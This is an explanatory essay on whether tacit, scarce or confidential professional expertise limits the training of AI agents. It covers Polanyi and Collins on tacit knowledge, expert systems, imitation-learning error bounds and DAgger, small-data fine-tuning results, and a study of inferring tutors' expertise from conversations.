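# Does scarce, unwritten or restricted expertise limit the training of AI agents?

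## What are tacit and guarded expertise, and why might they limit AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, using software, drafting documents and correcting its mistakes. Agents get much of their ability from people, because developers train them on human writing, records of skilled workers doing their jobs, and experts' judgments of the agents' own attempts. Some expertise barely appears in this material. Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Guarded expertise exists in records or in people, but confidentiality, ownership, contracts or professional rules keep it from outsiders. Researchers disagree about whether these gaps hold AI back in fields such as law and medicine. The disagreement predates language models. Philosophers were writing about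 tacit knowledge by the 1960s, and AI researchers encountered it soon afterwards.

Suppose a lawyer represents a company that wants to buy a smaller rival. The draft merger agreement is a hundred pages long, and she has enough time and goodwill to fight over perhaps four clauses. She gives way on which courts will hear disputes but holds firm on the definition of a "material adverse effect", the kind of setback that would let her client walk away before the deal closes.

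Some of what guides her is in treatises and published judgments, which set out how courts have read such clauses and which anyone can look up. Some is in her firm's files, which contain the concessions this seller's lawyers made in earlier deals, the drafts exchanged, and a memo on why a former client came to regret a loose definition. The firm owes its clients confidentiality, so nobody outside sees these. She also relies on knowledge she could not explain. The seller's lawyer paused a little too long over a question about one customer contract, and by the end of the call she had a fair idea where the trouble lay. She could give a trainee good reasons for choosing that clause, but a trainee who memorised them might still choose badly in the next deal.

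### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known sentence, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". A few years earlier, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) illustrated the idea with a cyclist, who keeps her balance by coordinating many small muscular acts. She can ride perfectly well even if she has no idea how she does it, or a quite mistaken one.

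Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to riding and relies on the movements that make it up without attending to them. If she switches her attention to the movements, she can no longer ride properly. A skilled person therefore struggles to describe the parts of a skill, because she is not attending to them while she uses it. Polanyi extended this explanation from bodily skills to judgment, and medicine was one of his main cases. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher.

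Polanyi accepted that tacit knowledge might eventually be uncovered. Studies of movement can identify some of the acts in a skill, and he thought that people might one day find out how cyclists stay upright. But he argued that cyclists can ride without knowing this, and that learning the separate acts is not enough, because the learner must still discover how to combine them. Similarly, a teacher can point at examples, but the pupil has to work out the rest alone.

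The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the single word "tacit" lumped together obstacles of very different depth. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted them by what stands in the way of saying the thing:

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons. Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
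- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of a language or the unwritten understandings that get a cyclist through traffic.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins maintained that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge. He thought only collective knowledge could not be explained "as far as we can foresee", and he allowed that some genius might find a way. He also insisted that a single piece of work usually involves all three kinds. On his account, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but the community that eats the loaves judges how much they may vary.

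Some of what the merger lawyer never told the trainee is relational, and she could explain it in a half-hour conversation. Her sense of what counts as a fair demand in this part of the market is collective, and she learned it by spending years among people who make such demands. A large share of a surgeon's tacit knowledge would also be somatic.

Collins's own example suggests that collective tacit knowledge is not a permanent barrier to AI. Native speakers follow rules of language that they cannot state, and language models now follow most of the same rules, having learnt them from an immense record of people talking and writing. Evidently, the records a community leaves can contain knowledge that its members cannot state. The harder cases are communities that leave few records or restrict access to them.

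Guarded expertise is distinct from tacit expertise. A sealed settlement file is guarded but wholly explicit, since every word is on paper, while a good driver's skill is tacit but open to anyone who sits in the passenger seat and watches. The two can be told apart by asking whether the obstacle would vanish if everyone concerned gave permission and did their best to explain. It would for the file but not for the driver. Collins classes deliberate secrets as relational tacit knowledge, but the remedies differ enough to justify keeping them apart. Money, consent or a change in the law can open a file, but none of them will make a driver able to describe what she does. Some expertise is both tacit and guarded, such as a lawyer's feel for a negotiation, which she exercises only in confidential meetings.

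### Expert systems and the knowledge bottleneck

AI researchers ran into the problem of tacit knowledge when they began to build expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and reason from them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts DENDRAL as the first. A group at Stanford University started it in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, which advised on infectious diseases, followed in the 1970s. Edward Feigenbaum, the group's leading figure, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge it contains and much less from general methods of reasoning. If so, progress depends on getting that knowledge out of the specialist.

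Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why that was difficult. Much of an expert's knowledge is private, he wrote, because the expert is "unable" to share it, not "unwilling". Like Polanyi, he pointed to apprenticeship as the evidence, since doctors would hardly need internships if the textbooks contained what the masters know. But he believed that a patient second party, whom he called the knowledge engineer, could extract the knowledge by working through a great many specific cases with the expert.

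His showpiece was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. Its knowledge consisted of 55 rules, none of which appeared in any medical textbook. Roughly, one rule was that if a patient has at least mild airway obstruction, at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume that exceed predicted values by stated margins, there is strong evidence of emphysema. The engineers got the rules from a single specialist, using 100 selected cases. They then tested the program on 150 new cases, and its diagnoses matched the human expert's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly they defined agreement. All this took under 50 hours of the specialist's time.

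PUFF is a counterexample to the view that unwritten knowledge cannot be written down, but it was a very favourable case. The inputs were a handful of numbers from an instrument, there were few possible diagnoses, and the specialist could say at once whether an answer was right. Most of what he knew seems to have been relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which he had not put into words because nobody had asked him patiently enough.

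Larger systems took longer to build. In *Knowledge Engineering*, a 1984 chapter, MYCIN's builders recalled that putting specialist knowledge into a program had been "a bottleneck" since the early days of DENDRAL. The expert would suggest a rule, the engineer would code it and rerun old cases, and the two would fix whatever had broken. The expert would then try new cases until something else went wrong, and the cycle would start again. Part of the trouble was that the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably too limited for solving hard problems. The team wrote software to speed up the exchange, but the infectious-disease specialists never used the full version routinely. Meanwhile, expectations outside the laboratories kept rising. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) described these expectations as unrealistic, reviewed some projects and offered guidelines for choosing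 tasks that suited the method.

The MYCIN chapter also briefly mentions that a program might skip much of the interviewing by learning from large stores of recorded experience, such as hospital records. A sister program to DENDRAL had already inferred some of its chemical rules from examples.

### Autor's paradox and the turn to examples

Engineers cannot program a computer to carry out a process that nobody explicitly understands, the economist David Autor argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, the name now used in debates about automation. Autor argued that it applies to a surprising number of ordinary tasks, including cracking an egg on the rim of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

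Autor saw engineers responding in two ways. One was to simplify the surroundings until the task no longer required tacit skill, which is why robots fit windscreens on an assembly line while human technicians replace broken ones at the roadside. The other was to use machine learning, which he called an "end-run" round the paradox. For example, a fixed list of features cannot reliably identify chairs, because some chairs lack legs or a back, and a looser list would include tables. A learning program instead works out statistically from a large set of labelled pictures which features make the label "chair" likely.

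He had doubts about how far this would go. A chair is a chair because somebody built it for sitting on, and a program that only compares appearances may miss that purpose. Some researchers he cited expected such programs to be right on average but wrong in the unusual cases that matter most. This forecast has held up only in part. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs without anyone having stated the rules of persuasion. The worry about unusual cases, which would trouble a doctor or a lawyer, is harder to dismiss.

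Learning from examples avoids the need for experts to explain what they know, but, as Autor noted, it requires large training databases. Experts must instead demonstrate their skill many times, where someone can record it. Guarded expertise had been a side issue when one cooperative specialist was enough, but it became much more important once the bottleneck was examples rather than explanation.

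### How developers train a model today

Training now happens in several stages, and experts play a different part in each.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly guesses the next word or word fragment. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual next word more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model can convincingly continue a legal brief or a hospital discharge letter. Experts contribute to this stage through what they write. The model can learn from published treatises but not from restricted files, and it picks up unspoken habits only as far as they have shaped what people wrote.

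The next stage is imitation learning, in which developers collect expert demonstrations, which are records of an expert doing a task, and train the model to reproduce what the expert did in each situation. The procedure is much the same as in the previous stage, but the material is far more selective. A finished contract shows only the lawyer's final result, while a trajectory, the full sequence of steps, also shows which clause she read first, what she looked up and which draft she threw away. An agent has to take the steps itself, so finished contracts are less useful for training it. The number of trajectories needed is partly a mathematical question, because an imitator's small errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered.

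Models also learn through reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries a task many times, a grader scores each try, and the training procedure makes whatever scored well more likely next time. Agents practise in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a grader. An environment might include a mock document store, an email account and an instruction to find the clauses that put the buyer at risk. According to Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, these environments have become central to how the leading companies train their models.

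The grader is easy to build when the work is easy to check, as with a computer program that either passes its tests or fails them. Verifiability is how easily and reliably one can tell whether a piece of work is right, and much professional work has little of it. For work that no test can check, such as legal advice, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria, and a person or another model scores each attempt against it. *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) considers cases where people can look back at an agent's work and tell good from bad, but could not have written a complete scoring rule beforehand. A senior partner reviewing a negotiation is in this position, because she has tacit knowledge of both how to do the work and what good work looks like.

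Pretraining needs experts who have written down what they know, imitation needs experts who can be recorded, and RL can work with experts who only judge attempts. Agents may still learn a skill that nobody can describe through imitation or RL. Guarded expertise is harder to use for both pretraining and imitation, because client confidentiality covers a recording of a negotiation as much as a memo about it. But experts can still judge attempts at an invented case without disclosing a real one.

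### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) usefully separates several meanings of "not enough data". The essay is about whether AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do the research.

In a shortage of quantity, the data already contains the skill, but developers need more examples. A model that reads pathology slides may have been trained on a few hundred examples of an uncommon tumour when it needs many thousands.

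Quality is the level of skill the examples show. Discharge letters are plentiful, but tired junior doctors wrote many of them at the end of a shift. A model trained to imitate them learns to write an average letter. To raise the standard, developers must filter out the poor letters or hire better doctors to write new ones.

Data coverage is about whether the data contain the skill at all. Forethought gives the example of a developer that has many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one. Merger agreements have the same problem. Public companies in the United States file theirs with the securities regulator, so a developer can collect thousands of signed agreements. But the agreements show almost nothing of the bargaining, the concessions or the clause that the buyer's lawyer decided to let go, so collecting more of them would not help.

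Tacit and guarded expertise mostly produce gaps in coverage. These are the easiest to overlook, because a developer can have a great many documents and still lack coverage. How much a gap matters depends on how well a model can apply what it learnt elsewhere. Forethought judges that abilities acquired through RL still transfer rather poorly. Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that training on a small set of chats advising users about ethical dilemmas cut misconduct to zero in a quite different test, where the model handled a dilemma itself using software tools. But that result concerns good behaviour, and it would be a stretch to infer that a model could learn a surgeon's or a negotiator's skill from related material in the same way.

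### The argument that scarce expertise limits AI

With these distinctions in hand, the case for a limit is short:

1. To do expert work well, an AI agent needs examples of experts doing that work.
2. In fields such as law and medicine those examples are few, unwritten or withheld.
3. Nothing else can replace them.
4. So the capability of AI agents stalls in those fields.

A popular version of this argument covers the whole economy. Today's learning algorithms need so much data that automating every job would take millions of trajectories of each, and collecting them would take years or decades. Forethought rejects this argument because it expects the algorithms to change. It argues that AI systems that have become very good at AI research would design a learning method with high sample efficiency, meaning that it needs few examples to acquire a skill. The method would need no more examples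 than a human trainee does and could learn from messy ones, so companies could gather the data in months. Forethought thinks a method invented in a data centre would also work in a hospital, because learning methods transfer far better than trained models do. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, yet the same learning algorithm mastered both games.

The reply counts against the "few" in premise 2, but it assumes that AI takes over AI research first, and Forethought grants that shortages of data could plausibly delay that step. The reply is weaker against "withheld". A trainee lawyer learns from a modest number of deals, but she does so inside the firm, with access to its files. An AI that needed only fifty examples would still need someone to give it access to them.

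The premises therefore need separate testing. Whether agents need expert examples, and how many, depends on how well imitation works when demonstrations are scarce. "Few, unwritten or withheld" combines three claims. "Few" depends on whether AI companies can buy what they lack, and "unwritten" on whether a model can learn from experts what they cannot put into words. "Withheld" depends on what the law and private contracts keep out of training data. It also depends on whether professional licences, such as those to practise law or medicine, restrict what an AI may learn or only what it may do.

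The argument depends most on premise 3. If agents can reach expert level by practising against a good grader, learning from other models or making their own examples, the conclusion would fail even if the first two premises were true. Readers can check the conclusion directly against how well AI systems now perform in law and medicine. A weaker version is that scarce expertise delays capability in some fields without capping it, and that difference matters a lot for forecasting AI. Even if the argument fails, a shortage of experts could weaken human oversight of AI, because the people who can demonstrate expert work are largely the same people who can check it.

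## How many expert demonstrations does an imitating agent need?

If agents learn by copying experts, a shortage of expertise matters more when they need more demonstrations. Theorists long believed that the number of demonstrations must rise steeply as tasks get longer. Newer results are more encouraging, but professional work only partly meets their conditions. Experiments with language models have produced large gains from fewer than a hundred examples.

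### Behaviour cloning

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It treats a demonstration as a series of pairs, each containing the state, or situation, the expert was in and the action they took. For a lawyer marking up a contract, the state is everything she has in front of her, including the draft so far, the client's instructions and the emails she has read, and the action is her next edit, search or message. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. Behaviour cloning searches a set of candidate policies, in practice the possible settings of a neural network, for the one that best predicts the expert's actions.

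Write s for a state, a for the expert's action in it, and π(a | s) for the probability that policy π gives to that action. Behaviour cloning picks the policy with the smallest total, over all recorded pairs, of

log(1 / π(a | s))

The penalty for that pair is zero if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Developers use the same penalty, called the log loss, when they train language models to predict the next word. Pretraining is therefore behaviour cloning on a huge scale, with people who put text online as the demonstrators.

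### How small errors compound

Demonstrations contain only states that the expert reached. Suppose an agent marking up a contract deletes a definition that later clauses rely on. The lawyer it learned from never did this, so no recording shows how to repair the draft. The agent is now more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from its training data.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the agent departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the states the expert visits, and that each step can cost between 0 and 1. Over a task of T steps, the agent's cost exceeds the expert's by at most

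T²ε

There are T chances to go wrong, each with probability ε on average, and a single mistake can spoil up to T steps. If the agent instead got back on track straight after each mistake, the extra cost would be only about Tε. For an error rate of 1%, the figures are:

| Steps (T) | Worst case (T²ε) | If each mistake stays contained (Tε) | Chance of a run without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
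| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 37% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, so its value for 50 steps is 0.99^50. Under that assumption, an agent that agrees with the expert 99% of the time makes at least one error in about four out of ten 50-step runs. The worst-case bound is errors on half the steps.

For that worst case to happen, the agent would have to get the first step wrong half the time, which averages out to a 1% error rate over 50 steps, and every bad start would have to ruin the whole run. If the same errors were spread evenly across the steps, and the first one still ruined everything after it, the expected loss would be about 11 steps.

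On this analysis, long tasks take much more expert work to teach than short ones. The error rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Doubling the length of a task quadruples T², so the developer needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound. Each demonstration is also twice as long, so the experts have to record eight times as many steps.

### Corrections from the expert

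Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It begins with ordinary cloning. The clone then attempts the task, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action she would have taken there. The developer adds these pairs to the earlier data, retrains on everything and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps herself, so that a weak clone does not spend its time in hopeless situations.

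The training data then include the agent's own mistakes and the right response to them. The bound on the extra cost improves from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If she cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

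Professional work includes both reversible and irreversible mistakes. A lawyer can restore a deleted definition in a minute if nobody has signed the contract, but she cannot take back an email that told the seller her client's highest price.

Language-model agents show the same pattern of errors. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix bugs in real software projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such bugs, plain cloning raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters from 11.2% to 22.9%, and a version of DAgger raised it to 27.3%. As plain cloning went on, the model's choices in the states it reached itself first moved closer to its teacher's and then further away, while under DAgger they stayed close.

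In software, many mistakes seem recoverable. *PivotOPD* (2026) traced failed runs back to an early mistake and found that guiding the model for a few turns afterwards could often rescue the run.

In both studies the expert was another AI model, which could answer at every step for very little money. A human specialist would have to understand each odd situation the agent had created before she could say what to do next. DAgger reduces the number of demonstrations needed but takes much more of the expert's attention, and it needs more rounds as tasks get longer.

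### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

The quadratic penalty turned out to depend partly on how researchers had analysed cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the number of demonstrations need not grow with the length of the task at all, if four conditions hold:

- Training uses the log loss. Older analyses simply counted wrong actions.
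- The expert's own policy is among the candidates the learner can choose.
- The learner uses one set of parameters for every step, as language models do, and does not learn a separate policy for each.
- The total reward for a task stays within a fixed range R, however many steps the task takes.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the agent's shortfall is then at most a constant times R·log|Π|/n, which does not include T. Here n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate policies.

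The proof measures error over whole runs instead of single steps. The agent and the expert pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is acting. With log-loss training, that chance falls in proportion to 1/n, whatever the length of the run, and a run with a disagreement can lose at most R. This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the error rate per step as given and asked how much loss would result.

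Each of these conditions matters, and some may not hold for lawyers and doctors. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task, which is still far better than growing with its square. Experts who vary their choices are a bigger problem. For example, a law partner may word the same clause differently on two days. With such experts, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each step also earns its own reward, the number needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

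The second condition, that the learner could in principle represent what the expert does, is the hardest to check when the expert is human. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined tasks in which the learner cannot observe the full state of the world. Cloning got markedly worse as these tasks got longer, and the learner's inability to represent the expert was a likelier cause than a shortage of samples. An agent trained on a lawyer's keystrokes may well be in this position, because the recording omits things she noticed, such as a pause on a phone call.

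Longer tasks also tend to be more complex. Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and the imitator did no worse on longer runs. In a third test, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the imitator did worse as the sequences grew, which they attributed to the expert's policy itself becoming more complex. Negotiating a merger is more like closing brackets than walking, since each concession constrains the ones that follow.

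Physical skills may be even harder to imitate. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that errors in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that in the worst case changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. The walking figure shows that the worst case need not occur, but it is a greater concern when imitating a surgeon's hand movements than a lawyer's edits.

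Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, access to an expert during training gives no general advantage over recorded demonstrations. Live correction does help in particular cases, such as when the expert's first move is intricate but any mistake in it is easy to repair. The agent can then learn the repair instead of copying the first move exactly.

That comparison measures the expert's work in whole labelled runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted single states instead. Their method runs the agent, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert what she would do there, and updates the agent before asking again. They proved that this beats cloning when a live answer costs much less than R/μ times as much as a recorded step, where μ is the most that one promptly corrected mistake can lose. If a task is worth 100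 points (R) and such a mistake loses at most 5 (μ), live answers are worthwhile when they cost well under 20 times as much as recorded steps. In simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. If a lawyer needs an hour to understand a deal before she can comment on one clause, her live answer could cost far more than 20 times as much as a recorded step.

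### Finished work and the steps behind it

All these results count demonstrations as trajectories, but most of what professionals leave behind is finished work. A signed merger agreement records only the final state. Pretraining turns such a document into a trajectory by treating each word as an action and the text before it as the state, but lawyers look things up, take instructions and change their minds while drafting, so this trajectory differs from the one they followed.

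Software developers leave a fuller record of their work than most experts do. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a code repository can link a reported problem to the files and edits that fixed it, but only a trajectory also captures what the tools returned and which attempts failed. Failed attempts are useful because they show what went wrong and how somebody recovered.

Trajectories, the step-by-step records of how experts work, are rare mainly because nobody needed them. A firm keeps a contract because it may have to enforce it, but it has no such reason to record which clause its lawyer read first. Recording also requires software installed in advance and the consent of the people involved, and it misses work done away from the screen.

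*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a program that collected demonstrations by logging the windows, clicks, typing and browser activity of two expert auditors. The program used markers such as waybill numbers to split the log into separate tasks, producing 555 trajectories. An AI model then turned these into structured records of what each auditor had consulted, noticed and concluded, and 476 of the records were usable. Because the log held only behaviour, the auditors' reasoning in these records is the model's reconstruction.

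Forethought estimates that, with the whole world's cooperation, 1,000 people in a job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. This is plausible for a common job, but some specialties have fewer than 1,000 practitioners. Forethought expects an AI to learn highly specific roles more slowly, by shadowing the one person who does the work.

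For now, developers mostly make up for missing human demonstrations with demonstrations by other AI models. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training on a stronger model's trajectories as the prevailing approach, and *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports building 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of trajectory data for one small model. This helps weaker models catch up efficiently, but it does much less to teach a skill that no model has yet, which would require a human expert.

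### What pretraining already supplies

Pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations an agent needs, and the log|Π| in Foster's bound gives a rough idea why. Demonstrations pick one policy out of the candidates. If each one ruled out half of those remaining, a million candidates would take 20 demonstrations and a thousand would take 10. A pretrained model has already learned what a contract is, so it only has to learn from the demonstrations which of its possible next actions an expert would take. A network that starts from random weights has to learn both from the demonstrations.

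*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on only 78 demonstrations of software development and research work, averaging 42,400 tokens each. The model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of long multi-step tasks, against 45.1% for GLM-4.5, the best existing model in the comparison. It also beat models trained on 10,000 examples.

There are reasons for caution about this result. The same group released the benchmark, and the demonstrations record people working with an AI system, so they are not purely expert work. The 78 demonstrations are also long and detailed, totaling more than three million tokens, so the dataset is larger than the count suggests.

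The CodeArts Model Team (2026) got a similar result in a narrower field in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. The team trained a model on fewer than 1,000 trajectories to write apps in ArkTS, the language of Huawei's HarmonyOS, and 61% of its programs compiled. The team's explanation is that a few good trajectories can bring out an agent's abilities when the model already understands code and can use tools. ArkTS is also closely related to TypeScript, which is all over the internet, so this is a favourable case in which the model had most of the skill before it was trained on the demonstrations.

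Other results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning the model described in *ZGCM-1* (2026) on agent trajectories alone made it worse at interacting with its tools, and mixing in general material fixed this. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), success at fixing software bugs kept rising as the developers added trajectories, so a small set did not capture all the gains. In corporate law, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), writing for the data vendor Mercor, reported that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks tripled an open model's score, though the model learned from scores on its own attempts rather than by imitation.

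The number of demonstrations needed varies. A few dozen to a thousand good ones can greatly improve a model's performance on work whose components it already knows. Software and research are among the best-documented kinds of work, so these experiments are weak evidence about the gaps that unwritten or restricted expertise leaves in training data.

### Can an imitator surpass the expert?

All the guarantees above measure how far the agent falls short of the expert, however skilled the expert is. Researchers therefore speak of a demonstrator ceiling, but imitators sometimes exceed it.

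An imitating agent can outperform its expert by averaging out her random errors. Suppose a radiologist reads scans correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes come from tiredness and fall at random. A model that always gives the reading she would most often give in that situation will avoid those mistakes. But it will copy her consistent errors, such as always overlooking the same kind of fracture.

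Developers can also select the best examples. *ClawTrack* (2026) collected about 20,000 trajectories from leading AI models and scored how well each one went about the task. Models trained on the 5,000 highest-scoring trajectories outperformed models trained on 5,000 random successful ones by 10 to 19 percentage points. The trained model then copies its demonstrators' best work, but a person or another model has to be able to recognise that work.

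A third method is to learn from several people with different strengths. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) had a model estimate how skilled each demonstrator was in each kind of situation and weight their examples accordingly. On tasks including robot control and chess, the resulting policy could outperform the best demonstrator. Given recordings of two partners, a model could similarly combine one's knowledge of tax with the other's knowledge of employment law.

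A model can sometimes outperform the demonstrator if it can infer the demonstrator's goal. The method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) ranks attempts from worse to better, infers the goal from the ranking and trains a model to pursue it. It beat the best demonstration in 8 of 9 simulated walking tasks and Atari games. These tasks and games have a simple goal, such as a score or a distance covered. The goal of a negotiation is much harder to infer from a ranking, because a good result depends on what the client would have accepted.

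The ceiling matters less for reaching expert level than for going beyond it. An agent that matched a good specialist would already disprove the claim that scarce expertise keeps AI below her level. But the specialists who agree to be recorded set the ceiling, and they may not be the best in their field. Forethought argues that developers can't get data better than the best human work from people, so they have to generate it, for instance by letting a model think for longer or practise against a grader. It expects this to cause a one-time slowdown, which may be small because training data in many areas have already been approaching that level, plausibly without any slowdown in AI software progress.

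## Can a model learn from experts what they cannot put into words?

Demonstrations can pass on unwritten expertise only if it affects what the expert visibly does, as it often does. The merger lawyer cannot explain how she chooses which clause to fight over, but her choice in each deal is evidence of what she knows. Studies of maths tutors and customer-support agents suggest that language models can learn some of this unwritten expertise from records of people at work. In both studies, though, the work happened in typed chat, so the records contained nearly all the information available to the workers. A record of a negotiation or a surgical operation would leave out much more.

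### Inferring a skill from choices

Suppose the lawyer concedes more readily when the seller seems to have another bidder. A model will predict her decisions better if it learns to spot signs of another bidder in the emails, so behaviour cloning pushes the model towards the cues she relies on, even if she does not know she relies on them.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge. It uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it represents the rule only implicitly but the rule still causes its behaviour. If so, a skill could pass from a lawyer to a model without anybody stating it. People may still want the skill stated so that they can check it or teach it to a trainee, and a language model can try to do this by describing the pattern it finds in a set of examples.

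### Many rules fit the same record

Inferring an expert's knowledge from their choices is unreliable, because different methods can produce the same choices. Weber and Taneja (2026) describe this problem in *The Digital Apprentice*, even though their company, Pheo, develops agents that learn by observing a professional. They call the task an "ill-posed inverse mapping" because any finite set of observations fits many accounts of how the person thinks, and a single channel, such as text, records only part of what happened.

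Suppose each deal is described by three yes-or-no facts: whether the seller depends on one big customer, whether a regulator oversees its industry, and whether it needs cash soon. There are then eight kinds of deal. A rule for when to fight over the "material adverse effect" clause must give a yes-or-no answer for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the recorded deals cover only five kinds, 2³ = 8 rules match every recorded decision, and they disagree about the other three kinds. More recordings of the same five kinds would not narrow the choice.

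A pretrained model has processed a great deal of legal writing, so it will lean towards those of the eight surviving rules that make ordinary legal sense. This helps when the expert is conventional but misleads the model when her skill lies in departing from the textbook. Developers can also ask her to decide invented cases of the three missing kinds, and each answer halves the number of remaining rules.

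Such questions do not help when the record omits the cue. Suppose the lawyer handles ten deals whose files look alike, and fights over the clause in the six where the seller's lawyer hesitated on the phone. From the files, a model can learn only that she fights 60% of the time. If it always fights, it will differ from her in four deals out of ten, and more files will not lower that rate.

In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) argues that cues such as rising tension or fading trust are central to high-level expertise. Experts notice these cues before any formal indicator changes, and documents, task logs and short records of an interaction often omit them. Yuan proposes following experts over long periods and having them confirm whether a system has read the cues correctly. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiment, so it does not show how much any particular job depends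 on such cues.

### Guidance for maths tutors

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares what experts could say about their work with what a model inferred from examples of it. The examples come from online maths-tutoring conversations with children in the first to fifth grades, assembled by an earlier research team. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given instead. The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a framework with three steps, in which the tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind it. The framework lists options for each step, with strategies such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.

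Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. The steps it listed included acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and offering a corrective example. In the first test of this guidance, GPT-4o used it to reply to 122 mistakes from conversations outside the 320. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths each replied to five mistakes, with one version of the guidance or none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first test also for sounding human.

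| Guidance | Gain in GPT-4o's replies over no guidance | Novices' remaining gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guidance drawn from conversations improved GPT-4o's replies by 0.246 points more than the experts' own framework did, and narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more. Both differences are statistically significant, though the first is small on a ten-point scale. The negative gap in the last row means that novices scored slightly above the experts, but the margin of error (−0.78 to 0.61) is too wide to conclude that they had caught up.

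Without example conversations, GPT-4o's guidance was only about as good as the experts' framework. With one to three, replies based on its guidance scored near or below the human experts' replies. With more, they scored consistently above the experts' replies, and the scores then levelled off.

Most of the advantage over the experts' framework was in warmth of tone. In the first test, the replies gained 0.448 points for caring and 0.170 for usefulness, but the usefulness gain could be due to chance. Among the novices, the caring gap shrank by 0.818 points more than under the experts' framework, and there was no detectable difference in usefulness. The guidance for tutors was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of the replies from novices who had read it opened with something like "Great job".

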